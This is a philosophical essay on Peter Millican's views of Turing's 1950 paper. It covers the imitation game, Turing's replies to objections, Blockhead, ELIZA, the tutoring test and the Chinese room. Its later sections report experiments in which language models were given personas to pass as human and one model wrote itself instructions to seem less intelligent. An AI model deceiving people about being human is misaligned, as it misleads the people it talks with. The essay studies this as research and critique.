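# Peter Millican on Turing's 1950 paper and the Turing test

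## How Millican reads Turing's 1950 paper

The Turing test is a proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent by seeing whether it can pass for a human in a typed conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) described it in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (*Mind*, 1950), and philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant and whether the test works. Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that the test fails but that Turing's main conclusion, that machines can be intelligent, is still right, for reasons found in Turing's more technical paper of 1936.

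Millican is best known for his work on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. He taught computing alongside philosophy at Leeds for twenty years, and at Oxford he developed the degree in computer science and philosophy, which took its first students in 2012. He and the philosopher Andy Clark edited *The Legacy of Alan Turing* (1996), two volumes from a 1990 conference on the 1950 paper, and he contributed an introduction. He later wrote an essay, "The Philosophical Significance of the Turing Machine and the Turing Test" (2013), and a chapter, "Alan Turing and Human-Like Intelligence", in Muggleton and Chater's *Human-like machine intelligence* (2021). In 2018 he gave eight lectures, *Alan Turing on Computability and Intelligence*, which the University of Oxford released in January 2021. The sixth goes through the 1950 paper section by section.

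### The game

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and, within a paragraph, replaces it with what he calls the imitation game. The game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. C questions them both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly, so if asked about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. B tries to help C. Turing thinks her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though protesting that she is the woman does her no good, since A can say the same. Everyone types, ideally over a teleprinter, so that C can't tell A and B apart by their voices.

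Over many games, interrogators would correctly identify a perfect impostor only about 50 per cent of the time. Millican points out that he could hardly do better, since that would mean being more convincing as a woman than the woman. Turing then lets a machine take A's part and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before.

Millican finds this swap of questions peculiar. Turing justifies it by saying that using ordinary usage to settle what "machine" and "think" mean would amount to something like a Gallup poll, which is absurd. But philosophers often ask what knowledge or free will is, and nobody supposes that they must either run a survey or replace the question. The new question is also of a different kind. "Can machines think?" seems to have a yes-or-no answer, whereas how well a computer does at a parlour game is a matter of scores. Millican eventually explains the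 swap as a tactic to move readers away from souls and other matters that Turing thought irrelevant, and towards what a machine might do.

Millican thinks Turing's opening section leaves open what the computer has to pretend to be, but that sections 2 and 5 settle it. If the computer simply takes the man's part, it should imitate a woman. But in section 2 Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give, and in section 5 he restates the question so that a man takes the part of B. That would make no sense if the contest were over who is the woman. Millican concludes that "man" has its old sense of "person", and that the contest is between a computer and a human being of either sex, which is the version now called the Turing test.

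Bernardo Gonçalves, who has written at length on the history of the test, is less inclined to reconcile the paper's different descriptions of it. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), he finds a series of versions, in which the machine imitates a woman, a man, a human being or another machine, and he doubts that anyone can derive a single experimental protocol from them. Millican's answer holds at least for section 5.

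### What a pass would prove

Section 2 of Turing's paper gives sample questions and answers. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines, saying, "I never could write poetry." Asked to add 34957 and 70764, it pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. It then takes fifteen seconds to solve a very simple chess problem. Millican, a correspondence chess grandmaster, remarks that Turing can't have been much of a player if he thought that mate took fifteen seconds to find. He makes more of the pause before the sum, which is meant to deceive, since a computer would have the total at once. The total is also too low by 100, which may be part of the deception.

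To pass the Turing test, a machine may have to hide its speed at arithmetic, which is odd for a test of intelligence. Millican illustrates the problem with an alien from the planet Zog, who does the sum instantly and has no hair to describe. The interrogator would identify it immediately, but nobody would conclude that it was stupid. Turing called this objection a very strong one, but replied that if a machine can nevertheless play the game satisfactorily, we need not let the objection trouble us. Millican infers that Turing meant passing to be a sufficient but not a necessary condition of intelligence, so an intelligent machine might fail. The inference seems right. Turing never states the condition outright, but his reply would not answer the objection if passing did not establish intelligence.

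Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, and Diane Proudfoot use the same sort of case against a different target, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* calls the orthodox interpretation. On this reading, the game supplies an operational definition: a machine thinks if and only if its behaviour in the game matches a human being's. The "only if" makes the definition false, because an intelligent alien could fail the game. In *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, a review of the books that Millican and Clark edited, Copeland and Proudfoot take another counterexample from Donald Michie, a close associate of Turing's. Human experts are often bad at explaining how they reach their judgements, so a machine that explained its own too fluently would give itself away. They also cite a broadcast in which Turing declined to define thinking and treated whether a machine could pass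 the test as a separate question from whether it could think, though close enough for his purposes.

Copeland and Proudfoot agree with Millican up to this point, but they differ over what Turing is claiming once the definition is set aside. They credit him with little more than the claim that the game separates a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. Millican credits him with asserting a sufficient condition, which is a much bolder claim, and goes on to attack it.

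The bias towards human beings was weaker in the game's first form. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, traces that form to the closing paragraphs of a report Turing wrote in 1948, in which a weak chess player has to tell whether the opponent is another weak player or a person working through a paper program. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) argues that concentrated, rule-governed play may make the human being look like a machine. This helps the machine in a way that open conversation does not.

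Millican thinks the best argument for the test is probably the one in section 6. Turing imagines an interrogator questioning a witness about a sonnet the witness has written, which opens with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan. The witness agrees, but says nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The interrogator asks whether Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, reminds the witness of Christmas, and the witness says he does, in a way. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The witness suspects a joke, and explains that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

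The exchange is short, but following it requires a grasp of metre, the associations of words, a character from a novel and what a phrase implies. Millican thinks this would be about as strong as evidence of intelligence could get in 1950, when Turing had no robots to point to, provided that there was no trickery, such as canned replies, and that the machine kept up the standard across a range of topics. He does mean evidence, since in the following lecture of the University of Oxford series he separates behaviour that would count as intelligent by definition from behaviour that only something intelligent could plausibly produce. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives three explanations of Turing's purpose. Millican's view fits the one it labels inductive, on which success in the game is a sign of something further about the machine. The behaviourist view is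 that there is nothing more to thinking than behaving as if you think.

Millican's first condition is awkward, though, because an interrogator at a teleprinter cannot check for canned replies. If someone has to look inside the machine before its sonnet counts, the conversation alone no longer settles the matter.

### Propaganda or thought experiment

How much weight to give details like these depends on how seriously Turing meant them. Robin Gandy, Turing's doctoral student, close friend and literary executor, recalled in the 1996 volume that Turing intended the paper less as "a penetrating contribution to philosophy" than as propaganda. Turing wrote it quickly and with enjoyment, and read passages aloud to Gandy with a smile and sometimes a giggle. According to Gandy, Turing wanted to persuade philosophers, mathematicians and scientists that computers were more than calculating engines and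 could behave in ways one would have to count as intelligent.

Millican begins his lecture with this recollection and warns that readers often take the paper more seriously than they ought to, but he doesn't dismiss the paper. On his reading, Turing is addressing people who are very disinclined to call any computer intelligent, and asks whether they would still refuse if one could talk like the sonnet-writer. Turing expects that they would give in and that usage would change too. Late in the paper, Turing admits that he has no very convincing positive arguments and leaves the matter to an experiment at the end of the century.

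That is close to Gonçalves's view. Gonçalves (2020) argued that Turing can only have meant the game as a thought experiment, and that it grew out of a real controversy with the physicist Douglas Hartree, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In the later paper he adds that Turing wanted to detach "thinking" from the human species, much as "universe" had once been detached from the Earth. Turing's remark about doing the experiment is the obvious difficulty for this view, and Gonçalves treats it as the crux. Still, his history fits reasonably well with Gandy's story of the giggle, since the controversy would have given Turing people to persuade and so a reason to write propaganda. Millican also links the paper to Jefferson. He explains that the interrogator first asks for a sonnet because Jefferson had used sonnets as an example of something a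 machine would have to write out of real feeling.

### Eight of the nine objections

In Section 6, Turing responds to nine objections to machine intelligence. Millican thinks Turing goes most wrong in his response to Jefferson's argument from consciousness. Millican mostly sides with Turing on the other eight, with varying enthusiasm.

Millican thinks Turing hardly meant his discussion of two of the objections as philosophy. The theological objection is that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to human beings and not to animals or machines. Turing asks why God shouldn't give a soul to a computer. Millican finds this flippant and moves on, because he thinks anything significant in the objection comes up again under the consciousness objection. The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. Turing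 replies that people who feel this way need consolation rather than refutation, and that they might perhaps find it in the transmigration of souls. Millican enjoys the joke, but doubts that a journal like *Mind* would print the paper today without much heavier editing.

Turing meant the objection from extrasensory perception seriously, though it reads like another joke. He believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. The experiments of the American parapsychologist J. B. Rhine had impressed him, and Millican finds it plausible that Turing's interest stemmed from the early death of his friend Christopher Morcom. If telepathy were real, a human witness could guess hidden cards better than chance and a computer presumably could not, which would undermine the test by letting the interrogator tell them apart. Millican thinks the worry made sense given Turing's belief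 in telepathy, but that the evidence for telepathy has not held up.

Under "various disabilities", Turing lists things people have insisted no machine will ever do: be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, make mistakes, do something really new. The machines of 1950 could do none of them, but, as Millican observes, it takes an argument to show that no machine could. Several items repeat the consciousness objection, since enjoying strawberries, for example, presumably requires feeling something. Millican finds the complaint about mistakes odd, because we normally think of intelligent people as making fewer of them. A programmer can also build mistakes in, as the programmer of Turing's witness may have done with its arithmetic.

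According to two further objections, human beings are the wrong sort of thing for a digital computer to copy. One is that the nervous system is continuous, while a digital computer moves in discrete steps. A small error in the information about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the impulse that leaves it. Millican accepts Turing's reply that a discrete machine can imitate a continuous one, and holds that it can generally do so as accurately as one likes. This slightly overstates the accuracy possible where tiny differences grow into large ones, an effect Turing himself describes. But the game doesn't require such accuracy, because the computer only has to answer as some person might, not predict what a particular brain would have said.

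According to the argument from informality of behaviour, we would be no better than machines if each of us had a definite set of rules of conduct to live by, but there are no such rules, so we are not machines. Turing and Millican both call this a fallacy, and it is an elementary one, because the first premise allows for machines that have no rules of conduct. It also depends on confusing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct tell people what they ought to do, such as stop at a red light, while laws of behaviour are natural laws that determine what people actually do. It would be very hard to show that we are free of such laws. Millican, a Hume scholar, can draw support from the first *Enquiry*, where Hume held that these laws govern human action even though we don't know what they are.

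#### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

The mathematical objection is much more substantial. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any system of axioms and rules that covers arithmetic and proves only truths, a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Roughly, the sentence states in code that the system has no proof of it. A proof would make the sentence false, and the system proves only truths, so the system cannot prove the sentence, and the sentence is true. In 1936 Turing had proved a related result, that no machine can work out, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. In 1950 he applied this to the imitation game. The interrogator describes a machine and asks whether it will ever answer "yes" to any question. If the described machine is suitably related to the computer being questioned, the computer must either answer wrongly or not answer at all.

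The philosopher J. R. Lucas built an argument on Gödel's theorem in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed his own version. They argue that a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning to see the truth of a sentence that a given machine cannot prove, so the mind is not a machine. Millican credits Turing with anticipating this argument and endorses his answer that human beings have limits too, and that outdoing one machine in one respect doesn't amount to outdoing all of them. Paul Caro's review of the 1996 volumes, *Guided Turing* (Times Higher Education, 1997), quotes Turing's phrase for such a victory, a "petty triumph".

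That answer is too quick as it stands. Lucas doesn't need to beat every machine at once, only whichever one somebody puts forward as a model of his own mind, and Gödel's method gives him a way to do that each time. The weak point in his argument is that he has to know the machine never proves a falsehood in order to see that its Gödel sentence is true. It is hard to see how he could know that about a machine complicated enough to do everything a mathematician does.

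Turing had answered this point before he wrote the 1950 paper. Copeland and Proudfoot's review cites his 1947 lecture and 1948 report, in which he asks for fair play for the machine. He argues that the theorems apply only to a machine that must never make mistakes. Mathematicians make mistakes, especially when they try out new methods, and we don't consider them unintelligent for it. If the machine is allowed mistakes too, the theorems set no limit on how intelligent it can be. Copeland and Proudfoot also point out that Lucas's argument, even if it worked, would show only that the mind is not a Turing machine, the device that Turing defined in 1936 to capture step-by-step calculation. In 1939 Turing described notional machines that can solve problems no Turing machine can, and someone who believes that the mind is a machine could still claim that it is one of those. Penrose concedes, with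 some discomfort, that his version of the argument applies to much more than Turing machines, which makes it hard to say what scientific account of the mind he could accept.

Millican calls the objection potentially important but sets it aside after a few minutes. He is right that it doesn't defeat Turing's argument, but he leaves out the better reasons for thinking so. Copeland and Proudfoot complained that almost none of the contributors to the 1996 volumes had looked at Turing's less familiar papers, and Millican doesn't draw on them in his lecture either.

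#### Lady Lovelace

Turing quotes Ada Lovelace's remark, in Note G of her notes on Charles Babbage's unbuilt mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, that the engine has "no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. One of his replies is that machines often surprise him. This is weak by itself, since he admits that he is often surprised because he hasn't done the calculation. Millican gives a better example, in which someone writes a program for a game they have never played, such as three-dimensional noughts and crosses. The program tries out strategies against one another to see which do best, and ends up playing far better than its author. Millican thinks it would be odd to insist that the program is only doing as it was told, since it has learned something that nobody told it.

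A critic can answer that the programmer wrote the learning procedure, so the machine is still obeying, only indirectly. Millican suspects that anyone who pushes the point that far is really asking about free will or conscious agency. Perhaps so, but the critic may just be asking who deserves the credit. A more direct answer to that question is that human beings did not write their own learning procedures either, so if indirect obedience rules out originality in machines, it rules it out in people too. Turing touches on this when he asks who can be certain that their original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

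Turing's closing section proposes building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. He expects that its makers would often fail to predict or understand what it did. In 2018, Millican thought this plan was very unrealistic and that general understanding of language was extraordinarily difficult, though he noted that machine translation was improving through statistics on enormous amounts of data. Language models have since learned to converse using the same statistical approach.

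Millican also thinks that Turing's paper has hurt Lovelace's reputation, because people now know her as the woman who denied that computers could originate anything. Yet in Note A she had written that the engine might act on things besides number, so long as its operations could express the relations among them. If that held for the pitched sounds of harmony, the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music". Millican calls this prophetic, and it was prophetic about the range of things the machine could work on. She saw that a device for arithmetic could handle symbols of any kind, which is close to the idea on which he later rests his own case for machine intelligence. Note A is consistent with her denial in Note G, and she seems to have believed both. An engine given rules of harmony could produce pieces no one had heard before and still be doing what we know how to order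 it to perform.

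## Why Millican rejects the test and proposes a tutoring test

Millican's best case for the Turing test was a machine that could talk like Turing's sonnet-writer, provided nobody had stored its replies in advance. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with all its replies stored in advance. Millican opens the seventh lecture in the University of Oxford series with this example, but he doesn't think it proves much. He rejects the test instead because real programs can pass an easy version of it by tricks.

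### A machine with every conversation in memory

Block's machine, now often called Blockhead, stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints its next line. Its replies always make sense, so it would pass the Turing test. But it only looks up replies, and most people who hear about it agree that it isn't intelligent.

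Millican advises asking whether any thought experiment is at all plausible, so he calculates how big this memory would have to be. Suppose each side contributes ten sentences of ten words, and each word could be any of about 100. One sentence then has 100^10 possible forms, and a conversation of 20 sentences has 100^200, which is 10^400. The universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Replacing every atom with a universe would give 10^160 atoms, and three more rounds of replacement would give 10^400.

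The machine has to be ready for anything the interrogator might say, but it needs only one reply each time, so only the interrogator's ten sentences multiply the possibilities. That reduces the total to 10^200, which is still far too many to be practical.

Block had anticipated this kind of objection. He answered that the number of atoms in the universe doesn't matter, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and for that his machine only has to be logically possible. If "intelligent" just meant "able to keep up a sensible conversation", then even an imaginary machine with that ability would have to be intelligent, just as even an imaginary bachelor has to be unmarried.

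Block is right about the definition of intelligence, and Millican more or less concedes this. He thinks our reaction to Blockhead shows that we expect intelligent behaviour to come from clever processing with limited resources. He still argues that such behaviour is strong evidence of intelligence, because in practice only clever processing could produce it. Blockhead is impossible to build, so it doesn't undermine this claim, and he and Block can both be right.

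Millican adds a parody in which a program of only 50 lines, written in an ordinary programming language with no outside packages, plays chess like a grandmaster in real time. Nothing so crude could be intelligent, the argument goes, so playing like a grandmaster doesn't prove intelligence even at chess. Millican calls this argument rubbish because the program is a crazy hypothesis and anyone could invent a similar one about any skill.

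The parody is weaker than it looks. Block's machine seems stupid because he explains how it would work, whereas nobody knows how the 50-line program would work. If someone did write it, the natural reaction would be amazement that it did so much with so little, and it ought to score very well by Millican's own standard of clever processing with limited resources.

Small versions of Block's machine also exist. Chess programs use endgame tablebases, which list the outcome of every position with seven pieces or fewer. A program that consults one can play those endings perfectly without analysing them, so its play there is poor evidence of intelligence. Millican's reply to Block therefore depends on conversation being too varied to list, which his arithmetic shows.

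### Fooling the average interrogator

Turing forecast that by about 2000 computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator, given five minutes, would identify the players correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. Millican doesn't think anyone achieved this by 2000. He thinks AI researchers could have if they had tried, but that they were right not to try. He considers the forecast one of the most unfortunate passages in the paper, because it suggests that the longer a program can fool people, the closer it is to intelligence.

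Millican's main example is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It plays a psychotherapist and mostly repeats the patient's words. In Weizenbaum's published dialogue, the patient complains that men are all alike, and ELIZA asks in what way. She says that her boyfriend made her come to the session, and ELIZA repeats this with the pronouns changed. Much later she mentions bullies, and ELIZA asks whether they have anything to do with her boyfriend making her come to the session.

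Simple rules produce the whole exchange, including the last question, which looks perceptive. The word "alike" triggers "In what way?", which suits most sentences containing that word. A sentence about the patient's mother triggers a stock request to hear more about her family. If she says she needs something, the program asks what it would mean to her to get it, and it would ask the same question about wine. The program also saves some phrases beginning with "my" and brings one back when no other rule fits, which is how it returns to her boyfriend after she mentions bullies.

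Millican wrote a program called Elizabeth that lets users see and edit rules like these. One rule turns "my sister is younger than me" into a remark that the speaker is older than the sister, which seems to show understanding but only rearranges the sentence. He also used Elizabeth to reproduce Weizenbaum's dialogue, but had to reverse a couple of lines in the published script to make it work. He jokes that Weizenbaum cheated to get the line about the bullies.

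In 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had met Turing's 70 per cent criterion. Eugene was presented as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which provided an excuse for bad grammar. Millican describes a conversation in which someone asked it about the events in Odessa on 2 May that year, and its replies showed no knowledge of them. He says that programs of this kind quickly fail when anyone tries to have a sustained conversation with them instead of taking their vague replies at face value.

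Millican attributes the programs' success to the way people listen. Much ordinary talk, such as pub conversation, is sloppy, and listeners are used to filling in what a speaker must have meant. They also do this when the speaker is a machine that meant nothing by its words.

A stricter test would have longer conversations and more critical interrogators. Millican allows that conversation as good as the sonnet dialogue, over a wide range of subjects, might be a reasonable sufficient condition of intelligence. But he thinks such a test is too demanding, because the more a machine says, the more chances it has to show that it isn't human. He takes an example from Robert French's 1990 paper in *Mind*, in which an interrogator asks how well an invented, ugly-sounding name would suit a glamorous film star or a cuddly toy. Native English speakers can see at once that it would suit the toy better.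 Millican thought it would be extremely difficult to program a computer to match people on questions like this, and that failing them would reveal little about its intelligence.

By the last University of Oxford lecture, Millican's objection has become a dilemma. A generous test would pass chatbots, and a strict one would fail intelligent machines that miss our cultural cues. The first problem counts against Turing because it shows that passing under the conditions of his forecast doesn't establish intelligence. The second is much less damaging, since Turing had already accepted that an intelligent machine might fail, and passing a test that is too hard can still be a sufficient condition for intelligence. The dilemma is a good reason not to use the test to measure progress in AI, but it doesn't show that a machine could pass the strict version without being intelligent.

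### The tutoring test

Millican proposes replacing the Turing test with a tutoring test, in which a computer teaches a person a difficult subject and is judged by how well the person learns it. His example is chemistry, where a student has to understand how many complicated ideas fit together. A student who doesn't understand some part of it works with the system for, say, an hour. The system does well if the student then understands something new, ideally as well as they would have after an hour with a competent human tutor.

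The system doesn't try to seem human, so being fast, tireless or unusually well informed doesn't count against it. Unlike Eugene's makers, who had every reason to hide what it couldn't do, the makers of a tutor have good reason to build in more of the subject and make the connections clear, since that helps the student. Millican adds that work on the test might produce something useful. He suggested the tutoring test to Hugh Loebner, who ran an annual prize based on the Turing test, but Loebner wasn't interested.

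The proposal improves on Turing's test by removing the lying while keeping the comparison with a human being. But it measures a change in the student, which does not require an intelligent tutor. A good textbook or a recorded lecture can also teach chemistry. Millican points out that canned replies can serve tourists in Oxford quite well, since anyone who mentions the botanic gardens probably wants to know how to get there. Canned explanations of common student mistakes might work in the same way.

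ELIZA's tricks could even help with tutoring. A good tutor asks "In what way?" and "Can you think of a specific example?", and a student who tries to answer may see the point unaided. The student has then done the thinking, much as Weizenbaum's patient supplied the meaning. Conversely, someone can understand a subject but teach it badly, like a brilliant chemist whose students can't follow the explanations.

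A careful version of the test could deal with some of this. It would randomly assign students to the computer, a human tutor or a textbook, and then have them solve unfamiliar problems without help, since people can feel that they understand something when they don't. It would also let them ask questions the designers had not prepared for. Matching the human tutor under those conditions would show much more than fooling somebody for five minutes. The result would still be evidence about how the system works rather than a definition of intelligence, and Block could imagine a machine that passed by having every possible chemistry lesson in its memory.

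### Language models take the test

Millican's examples in 2018 were programs with hand-written rules. Large language models learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text, and they do much better at the imitation game. In the experiments Jones and Bergen (2026) report in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person.

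Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The five-minute version involved 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. The researchers told some models only that they were in a Turing test, and also gave others the persona of an introverted young person familiar with internet culture and slang. They then repeated the experiment with 205 new people and fifteen-minute conversations. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

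| System | 5 minutes, persona | 5 minutes, no persona | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |

Turing's forecast requires judges to choose the machine at least 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa achieved that even without a persona, about 25 years later than he predicted. When GPT-4.5 had a persona, judges chose it much more often than the real people, although Millican had thought it would be peculiar for a machine to be more convincing than a real person. Judges chose ELIZA over a human in nearly a quarter of the games, which is remarkable but still seven percentage points below Turing's mark. Its rules were therefore not enough, at least with judges in the 2020s. This doesn't refute Millican, who had claimed only that researchers could reach the mark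 by improving on such programs.

The personas support his complaint that the test rewards deceit. Judges tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human being, so posing as a shy young person helped GPT-4.5 seem human, as posing as a Ukrainian boy had helped Eugene. But Eugene's persona excused what the program couldn't do, whereas GPT-4.5 had to avoid seeming too fluent and too well informed. Millican's description of chatbots as disguising their lack of intelligence no longer fits the programs that pass. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

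Fifteen minutes is long enough to cast doubt on Millican's claim that chatbots collapse in sustained conversation, but other evidence supports him. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and set no time limit. Only one of their participants mistook the language model for the human. However, they used GPT-4, and GPT-4o did badly even in the five-minute games, so the choice of model may explain their result just as well as the extra time does.

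A newer model has since done well without a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, of 30 to 100 minutes each. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. They had predicted that the model would fail. At their request, the model wrote its own instructions for a persona. It described a young Finnish adult who should not try to seem intelligent and should avoid understanding things too quickly.

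These games were less demanding than their length suggests, because judges asked only about five questions each. The sample was also small, and by a rough calculation the result is compatible with a true accuracy of about two-thirds for the judges, which would still satisfy Turing's forecast. Millican's claim remains true of programs like Eugene, but it is out of date as a general claim about chatbots. None of these experiments shows how a current model would fare against a determined expert over several hours.

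The Finnish games also count against his view that cultural questions expose machines. Segersven and Henttonen chose Finland because they expected it to be hard for models, which have seen much less Finnish than English. Everyday Finnish also differs from the formal written language. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Yet the judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 of their interim judgements, and only two of those were correct.

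Some cultural knowledge may still be difficult to fake. In a 2025 game that Segersven and another colleague ran among rock climbers, a model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. French's questions about names are a different kind of test, and the closest large study to them is *Turing-like tests for language and vision* (2026), by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues. They ran 72,191 short tests on six tasks, including word association, and report that the difference between people and machines is shrinking, but do not report that it has gone. Still, nobody can now assume, as Millican did, that a few questions about how words sound to us will identify a computer.

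Language models also bear on Millican's answer to Block. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage that Turing allowed in his forecast. That is less than 10^13 bits, far too little to hold a table of 10^200 conversations, so the model can't be using such a table as Blockhead does. This supports Millican's claim that sensible conversation requires real processing in practice, but not his further assumption that the processing has to be clever.

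Turing's plan to educate a childlike machine has also held up better than Millican expected. Turing estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people might need fifty years to finish a program for the game, so he wanted a faster method. The machine would learn partly through rewards and punishments, and one option was to give it the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English. In the sixth University of Oxford lecture, Millican calls this incredibly naive and points out how much babies learn through their senses.

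He was wrong to think that learning couldn't take a machine that far, but language models didn't learn as Turing's child machine was supposed to. They learned to converse from far more text than any child could read, without needing eyes, ears or anyone to point at things and name them. Developers then train the models further by rewarding the replies that people prefer, which is closer to Turing's use of rewards.

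## Whether intelligence needs consciousness: Jefferson, Searle and Millican

A machine might hold a good conversation, or teach chemistry well, and feel nothing. Some of Turing's critics think such a machine would not be intelligent, however well it performed. Millican thinks it could be intelligent, and that Turing answered these critics in the wrong way.

### Jefferson's sonnet

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, gave the Lister Oration at the Royal College of Surgeons of England in June 1949, and the *British Medical Journal* printed it as *The mind of mechanical man*. Jefferson would not agree "that machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and could know it had written it. He also thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. At most it could signal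 such feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

Turing replied by taking the objection to its extreme. If only feeling counts, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would hold for other people, which leads to solipsism, the view that one's own mind is the only one. Two people would each believe that they think and the other does not. People usually avoid this argument by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected that most of Jefferson's supporters, faced with a machine that could discuss its sonnet, would drop the objection rather than accept solipsism.

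In the sixth University of Oxford lecture, Millican says that Turing conflates two complaints in this reply: that the machine lacks the real feelings intelligence requires, and that faking feelings is too easy to count as intelligence. The sonnet conversation is a good answer to the second complaint, because nothing about it looks easy, but it doesn't show that the machine feels anything. Millican thinks Turing should have said that a machine which kept up such answers would give us reason to call it intelligent, whether or not it had feelings.

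Turing comes close to saying this. Later in the same reply he admits some mystery about consciousness, but doubts that anyone has to solve it before deciding whether machines can think. Jefferson could also accept Millican's answer without taking back the words Turing quotes, since an intelligent machine that felt nothing would still not equal a brain.

The two complaints are easy to confuse, and the philosopher Wolfe Mays confused them from the other side in *Can Machines Think?* (1952). He argued that if a machine said it had toothache or enjoyed strawberries and cream, we would not take this as we would from a person, because we refuse to credit machines with private experience. He added that we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. But a recording is poor evidence of anything, including intelligence, whereas replies that a machine composed itself might be good evidence of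 its intelligence even if they were poor evidence that it had toothache.

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who annotated Turing's paper for a sourcebook on the test, would resist Millican's separation of intelligence from consciousness. He distinguishes doing, which other people can observe, from thinking, which he takes to be an internal state whose quality the thinker knows by introspection. On that usage, Millican's unfeeling machine does what thinkers do, but it doesn't think. Millican needs some reason to say that doing these things is enough for intelligence, and the American philosopher John Searle produced the best-known argument that it isn't.

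### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and rule books in English. People outside post in questions on cards, and he looks up the shapes in his books to find which shapes to write on the back. His answers make perfect sense to the people outside, but he doesn't know what any of them mean. In the first version, published in 1980, the questions were about a short story. By 1984 Searle had extended the argument to open conversation, so that the room could pass the Turing test.

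In the room, Searle does what a computer does when it runs a program. He handles symbols by their shape and arrangement (syntax) without using their meaning (semantics). Since he can follow the whole program without understanding Chinese, he concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle's argument is harder to answer than Blockhead because it works equally well for clever and stupid programs. Millican could tell Block that real conversation takes clever processing, but Searle can let the program be as clever as anyone likes and still carry out its steps by hand. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards human beings as machines. His most cautious claim is that a digital computer cannot have meaningful states purely by following an algorithm. Millican complains that Searle often goes further and denies computers mental states, cognitive processes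 and consciousness as if these were all the same thing.

The most popular answer, the system reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, like the central processor of a computer. He doesn't understand Chinese, but perhaps the man, the books and the symbols together do. Searle answers that the whole system has no more way of getting from syntax to semantics than the man has. In the seventh University of Oxford lecture, Millican borrows a reply from Jack Copeland. Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, but it doesn't follow that his company never has. A whole can have properties that its parts lack, so Searle needs a further argument to show that the room understands nothing.

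Searle did answer the system reply, though Millican passes over his answer. Searle says the man could memorise the rule books and do all the work in his head, outdoors. There would then be no room, and no part of the system outside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This makes the system reply look stranger but doesn't refute it. If someone asks the man in English whether he understands Chinese, he will say no, but if they ask in Chinese, the rules will have him write that he does. It isn't obvious that his English answer is true of everything going on in his head.

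According to the robot reply, the room's symbols lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world. If the computer were put in a robot with cameras and limbs, trees would trigger its symbol for a tree. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot's skull. Some of his symbols now come from cameras and others move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and shuffles them as before. Millican points out that this answer again infers the robot's ignorance from the man's, so it succeeds only if Searle can first defeat the system reply.

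Millican thinks that Searle and Turing are describing the same thing, a program that converses as well as a native speaker. It seems absurd to deny that the program is intelligent when we think about the conversation, as Turing asks us to, but absurd to say that it is when we think about Searle's baskets and rule books. Millican calls these two descriptions contrary intuition pumps, Daniel Dennett's term for thought experiments that work by prompting an intuitive judgement. If two descriptions of one system prompt opposite judgements, neither judgement is worth much without an argument to support it.

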